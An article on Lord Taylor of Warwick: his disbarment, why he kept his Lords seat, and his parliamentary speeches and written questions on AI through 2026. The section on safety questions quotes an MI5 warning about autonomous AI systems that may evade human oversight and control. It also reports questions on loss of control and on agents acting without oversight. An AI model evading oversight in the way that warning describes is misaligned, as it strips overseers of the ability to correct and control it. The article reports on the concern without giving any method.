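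On 25 May 2012, six days before Taylor's suspension from the House of Lords ended, a five-person disciplinary tribunal disbarred him and ordered him to pay £300 in costs. The Bar Standards Board describes the conduct behind the conviction as "dishonest or otherwise discreditable to a barrister". The decision ended his legal career 34 years after his call to the Bar, but did not affect his right to sit in Parliament.

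### Why he kept his seat

In 2011 the House of Lords could suspend Taylor but had no power to expel him or any other member. Peers attend under a writ of summons, a document from the Crown that calls each member to every new Parliament. Washminster's *Debate on suspension of certain members* (2009) reports that a committee of the House concluded in 2009 that peers could discipline one another but could not stop a writ from going to someone entitled to it. Expelling Taylor would have taken an Act of Parliament. Parliament had last passed an Act to strip peers of their titles in 1917, against men who had sided with the enemy in the First World War.

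An MP in Taylor's position would not automatically have lost his seat, though The Independent wrote that he would. The Representation of the People Act 1981 disqualifies an MP whose prison sentence is longer than a year, and Taylor's was exactly a year.

Parliament has since tightened the rules for peers, but neither of the two main changes affects Taylor. Section 3 of the *House of Lords Reform Act 2014* removes a member who is sentenced to more than one year in prison, and Taylor was sentenced to exactly one year. The section also covers only offences committed after it came into force, so he would have kept his seat even with a longer sentence.

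The House of Lords (Expulsion and Suspension) Act 2015 gave the House its first power to expel a member by its own vote. It applies to earlier conduct only if that conduct was not yet public knowledge when the Act took effect in June 2015. By then Taylor's offences had been public knowledge for years.

The government announced a further bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 that would create a way to remove peerages from "disgraced" peers. Whether it could apply to Taylor's 2011 conviction will depend on its criteria and on whether it covers past offences.

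### Sitting without a party

Taylor could return to the chamber from the end of May 2012, and he is still a member. He is formally a non-affiliated peer, since he did not join the Crossbenchers, though the BBC described him as an independent peer.

A non-affiliated peer has no party whip telling him how to vote, and he is unlikely to become a minister or opposition spokesman. The party groups and the Crossbenchers also share out most select committee places, so a peer outside them has less chance of getting one. Taylor told the BBC in 2011 that it would be up to the Conservatives whether they wanted him on their team. He said he was relaxed about it and had never been ambitious for office.

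He can still vote, speak in debates and propose amendments like any other member. At first he wanted to use his return to argue for prison reform, especially more training for prisoners and more community sentences. He thought Kenneth Clarke, then Justice Secretary, was on the right track but rather isolated. A peer without a party can pursue such a subject through all-party groups or by putting written questions to ministers, which he can do without anyone's backing.

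## Artificial intelligence in his speeches and written questions

### The science and technology debate

Artificial intelligence is now Taylor's main subject. He wanted to argue for prison reform when he returned to the Lords in 2012, but none of the written questions he tabled between January 2025 and July 2026 is about prisons. By late 2024 he was an officer of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which has no official powers. He mentioned the role in a debate on science and technology opened by Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer. His speech, which Parallel Parliament republishes from Hansard, shows his opinions better than his questions do, because in it he had to argue for a position.

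Taylor told the House that AI would destroy some jobs but create even more, and that people would need new skills. He offered no evidence for the forecast. He said that as chancellor of Bournemouth University he had told students about the skills "this AI revolution" required. He left that post in 2006, some sixteen years before ChatGPT appeared, so he may have raised the subject unusually early or been recalling a more general talk about technology. He also complained about immigration policy, citing the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank that had criticised the visa system as a barrier to hiring talented people from abroad, and asked how ministers would fill the skills gap.

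As a former barrister and judge, Lord Taylor saw the need for "some regulatory framework" for AI, but he thought too much regulation could stifle innovation. He did not say which rules he wanted or how much regulation would be too much, so almost any government could accept his position.

Lord Taylor worried about the power of social media companies, recalling that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had told him a few giant platforms were accumulating too much of it. He also wanted personal data protected, especially that of children, elderly people and other vulnerable groups, and compared this with his work at the film classification board. He asked what extra safeguards NHS patients' records would have. He ended by urging peers to embrace the new industrial revolution "with faith, not fear".

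### Twelve questions a week

The House publishes a peer's written question, and a minister replies in writing, normally within two weeks. Nobody debates the reply, and a peer who finds it unsatisfactory has to ask again or raise the matter elsewhere. The government decides which department answers. Taylor often addresses questions about AI to the Cabinet Office or the business department but receives the reply from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

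Lord Taylor's *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026* (2026), the list on his website, runs from 6 January 2025 to 13 July 2026. He never tabled more than six questions in a day. In the first three months of 2026 he tabled questions in eleven weeks, exactly twelve in each. When he fell behind early in the week, he caught up by Thursday. He went above twelve only once, with fifteen in the week of 29 June 2026. He seems to work to a quota, whether the House's or his own, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how strongly he feels about anything. The share about AI is more useful. The table counts every question that mentions AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

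| Month | Questions | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| June 2025 | 51 | 25 | 49% |
| September 2025 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| December 2025 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| January 2026 | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| March 2026 | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| May 2026 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| June 2026 | 51 | 47 | 92% |

AI already accounted for half of his output in January 2025. Its share was the lowest in the table in September 2025, so a comparison starting then would exaggerate the change, but the rise since December is still large. His weekly total has hardly changed, so he now covers other subjects less, including video games, which he asked surprisingly many questions about in early 2025.

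His 47 AI questions in June 2026 covered a wide range of subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | AI tools for the early detection of lung cancer |
| Safety and cyber security | 6 | criminals' use of AI to find flaws in software |
| Data centres and hardware | 5 | whether greenfield sites are suitable for data centres |
| Jobs and recruitment | 4 | whether AI screening of applicants complies with equality law |
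| Law and courts | 4 | AI legal services in lower-value civil claims |
| Finance | 1 | the skills that financial workers will need |
| Other | 17 | AI-generated images in property listings |

The subjects of his AI questions change quickly. In January 2026 he asked about finance more than any other AI subject, in 11 of 29 questions, and about health in only two. He returned to finance in July, asking about AI agents in financial markets and about chatbots that give people financial guidance. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction.

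### The safety questions

Only a small part of this output concerns the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI. Taylor's first listed question about that risk went to the Home Office in October 2025, six days after the Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a speech about future threats. The House of Lords Library quotes the Director General's warning about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

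Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November. He accepted that the "misuse or loss of control" of AI "poses serious risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The rest of the reply lists existing strategies and partnerships, including an agreement with the United States from that September. Hanson referred to the AI Safety Institute, a name the government had dropped in February 2025, and two paragraphs later to the AI Security Institute, its current name. Officials had probably compiled the reply from older material.

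Parallel Parliament's pages for this answer and several later ones do not name the peer who asked, but the dates and subjects match Taylor's list. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, made the same MI5 warning the subject of a short debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), eleven weeks after Taylor had raised it.

On 9 February 2026 he asked how the government would keep AI governance and safety frameworks effective as systems became more autonomous and complex. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answers for the science department in the Lords. She wrote that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had found many vulnerabilities, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with them before release. But she largely left safety frameworks to the companies,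 describing them as "developers' own risk management policies", which developers would need to adapt.

In a second question that day, Taylor asked about businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents and requested an assessment of the risks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lloyd pointed to an £11 million fund for AI assurance (independent checks on whether AI systems work as they should) and to the institute's research on autonomous systems. She did not give the assessment he had requested.

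Taylor asked two more questions of this kind on 4 March. One was about Britain's role in international AI safety and what ministers were doing to strengthen the institute's capacity, resources and partnerships. Lloyd replied that the institute has agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and coordinates an international network on testing advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament. She gave no budget or staff numbers. The other question was about the cyber risks of AI systems with access to large amounts of company and public data. Lloyd recommended the government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, according to Parallel Parliament. Thirteen months earlier, Taylor had asked how the code would help businesses.

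He returned to the subject three times in June 2026. On 10 June he asked whether new regulatory safeguards were needed to keep AI under effective human oversight and control. Six days earlier, Lord Holmes of Richmond had led a debate on the case for an AI bill covering every sector of the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 11 June Taylor asked how effective the safeguards were on Anthropic's Mythos model and other frontier systems, the most capable of their time. On 22 June he again asked about businesses' use of autonomous agents "without human oversight".

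In a separate exchange in the Lords on 16 June, a minister said that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute used that access to look for risks. This answers part of what Taylor wanted to know, but it does not show how well the safeguards worked.

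### The government's position on regulation

According to the replies Taylor received, the government relies mainly on existing law and regulators. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told him in January 2026 that banks using AI agents remain responsible for complying with the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. In another reply that month, Livermore described the government's stance on AI regulation as "pro-innovation". Both replies appear in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Taylor of Warwick Alert Sample* (2026).

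In October 2025 Taylor asked what would protect people's data while companies tested AI under relaxed regulations. Lloyd replied that the scheme, the AI Growth Lab, would run supervised trials and allow "targeted regulatory modifications", according to Parallel Parliament. On 16 July 2026, three days after the last entry on Taylor's list, a minister told the Lords that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. The minister presented it as a way to make regulation drive growth.

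None of this conflicts with what Taylor said in 2024. He wanted some regulation but not too much, and ministers would probably say they are providing that. It is harder to tell whether their replies have satisfied him, because written questions don't let him respond to the answers.

### An exchange about the NHS

In one of his questions on 10 June 2026, Taylor asked whether existing law and regulation "adequately allocate responsibility" when an AI tool used in an NHS clinical decision causes harm. If a doctor follows a bad recommendation, the fault might lie with the doctor, the hospital that bought the tool or the company that made it, and an injured patient may not know whom to sue.

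UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026) gives 24 June as the deadline for a reply, and the health department answered a week early. The minister said existing frameworks provide "a strong basis" for allocating responsibility, and listed negligence law, professional standards, product liability and several regulators. Clinicians remain responsible for decisions about their patients and must use their own judgment when using AI.

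The minister was less certain about who would be responsible for an incident, saying that it would probably involve several parties and that their shares of responsibility would depend on the circumstances. The minister added that AI raises new questions about dividing responsibility between manufacturers, software licensors and users. The department had therefore commissioned NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, to assess how the existing frameworks apply to AI and to make the position clearer.

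The minister did not quite say that the frameworks were adequate, and the department would be unlikely to have commissioned that work if it had been sure. Hospitals and patients' lawyers could now watch for NHS Resolution's report, but the minister gave no date for it. By 13 July, Taylor had sent the health department six more questions about AI but had not asked the obvious one, when NHS Resolution would report.

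### What the questions reveal about his views

In 34 of his 51 questions in June 2026, Taylor asked what "assessment" ministers had made of something. A peer can ask that without taking a position, and Taylor's questions cover different concerns about regulation. In April 2025 he asked how regulating AI development affects investment in it, and less than seven weeks later he asked about the need to regulate the industry and the harm it might do unregulated. These concerns are compatible, and he raised both in his speech, but the questions do not show which he would prioritise.

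Many of his questions are about recent news. When the consultancy Accenture bought the British AI company Faculty in January 2026, he asked about it twice within a week. He asked about rail safety after an AI-generated picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster led to trains being cancelled, and about investment after *The Times* reported that OpenAI had paused a British data centre project.

He also repeats himself, asking five times between February and June 2026 about unfairness in AI recruitment tools, twice in almost the same words. He rarely takes up the minister's previous answer, so the repetition may not be persistence. When he asked a second time about AI agents in business, for example, he ignored the assurance fund that Lloyd had described in reply to his first question.

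Repeating a question can draw out new information when policy is changing. In July 2025 ministers answered his question about AI and customer service jobs by citing a report from November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When he asked about automation and employment in May 2026, Lloyd cited a new AI and the Future of Work Unit, which had published its own initial assessment (Parallel Parliament). In April 2026 he asked about AI tools that draft legal letters and documents, and Lloyd replied that the government had made no specific assessment of their use in private legal practice (Parallel Parliament).

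Other replies contained very little information. On 19 January 2026, Livermore gave word-for-word the same answer to two of his questions, one about technology companies' share offerings and the other about investors withdrawing money from British equity funds. In late April, Lloyd told him that there was no time to answer a question about AI in skilled trades before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session, and that ministers would write to him directly, as Parallel Parliament records. Taylor seems to have had doubts about the process. In April 2025 he asked the Leader of the House whether departments were using AI to help answer written questions, and whether this affected the integrity of the answers.

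By May 2025 Taylor had registered consultancies with two data companies that use AI. Peers must declare any interest relevant to a question. UK Parliament's records show no declared interest for his questions on the government's AI action plan, AI growth zones and AI skills in May and June 2025, or for the NHS question a year later. He named neither company in these four questions, and none of them would obviously benefit either one, so he may well have had nothing to declare.

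His questions about work are the best evidence that his emphasis has shifted since the speech towards the people who might lose out from AI. In 2024 he was confident that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He has since asked about content moderators losing their jobs to AI, income support for workers it displaces, and the supply of entry-level jobs for graduates. He has never withdrawn the forecast, and he still asks how to get more businesses to adopt AI.
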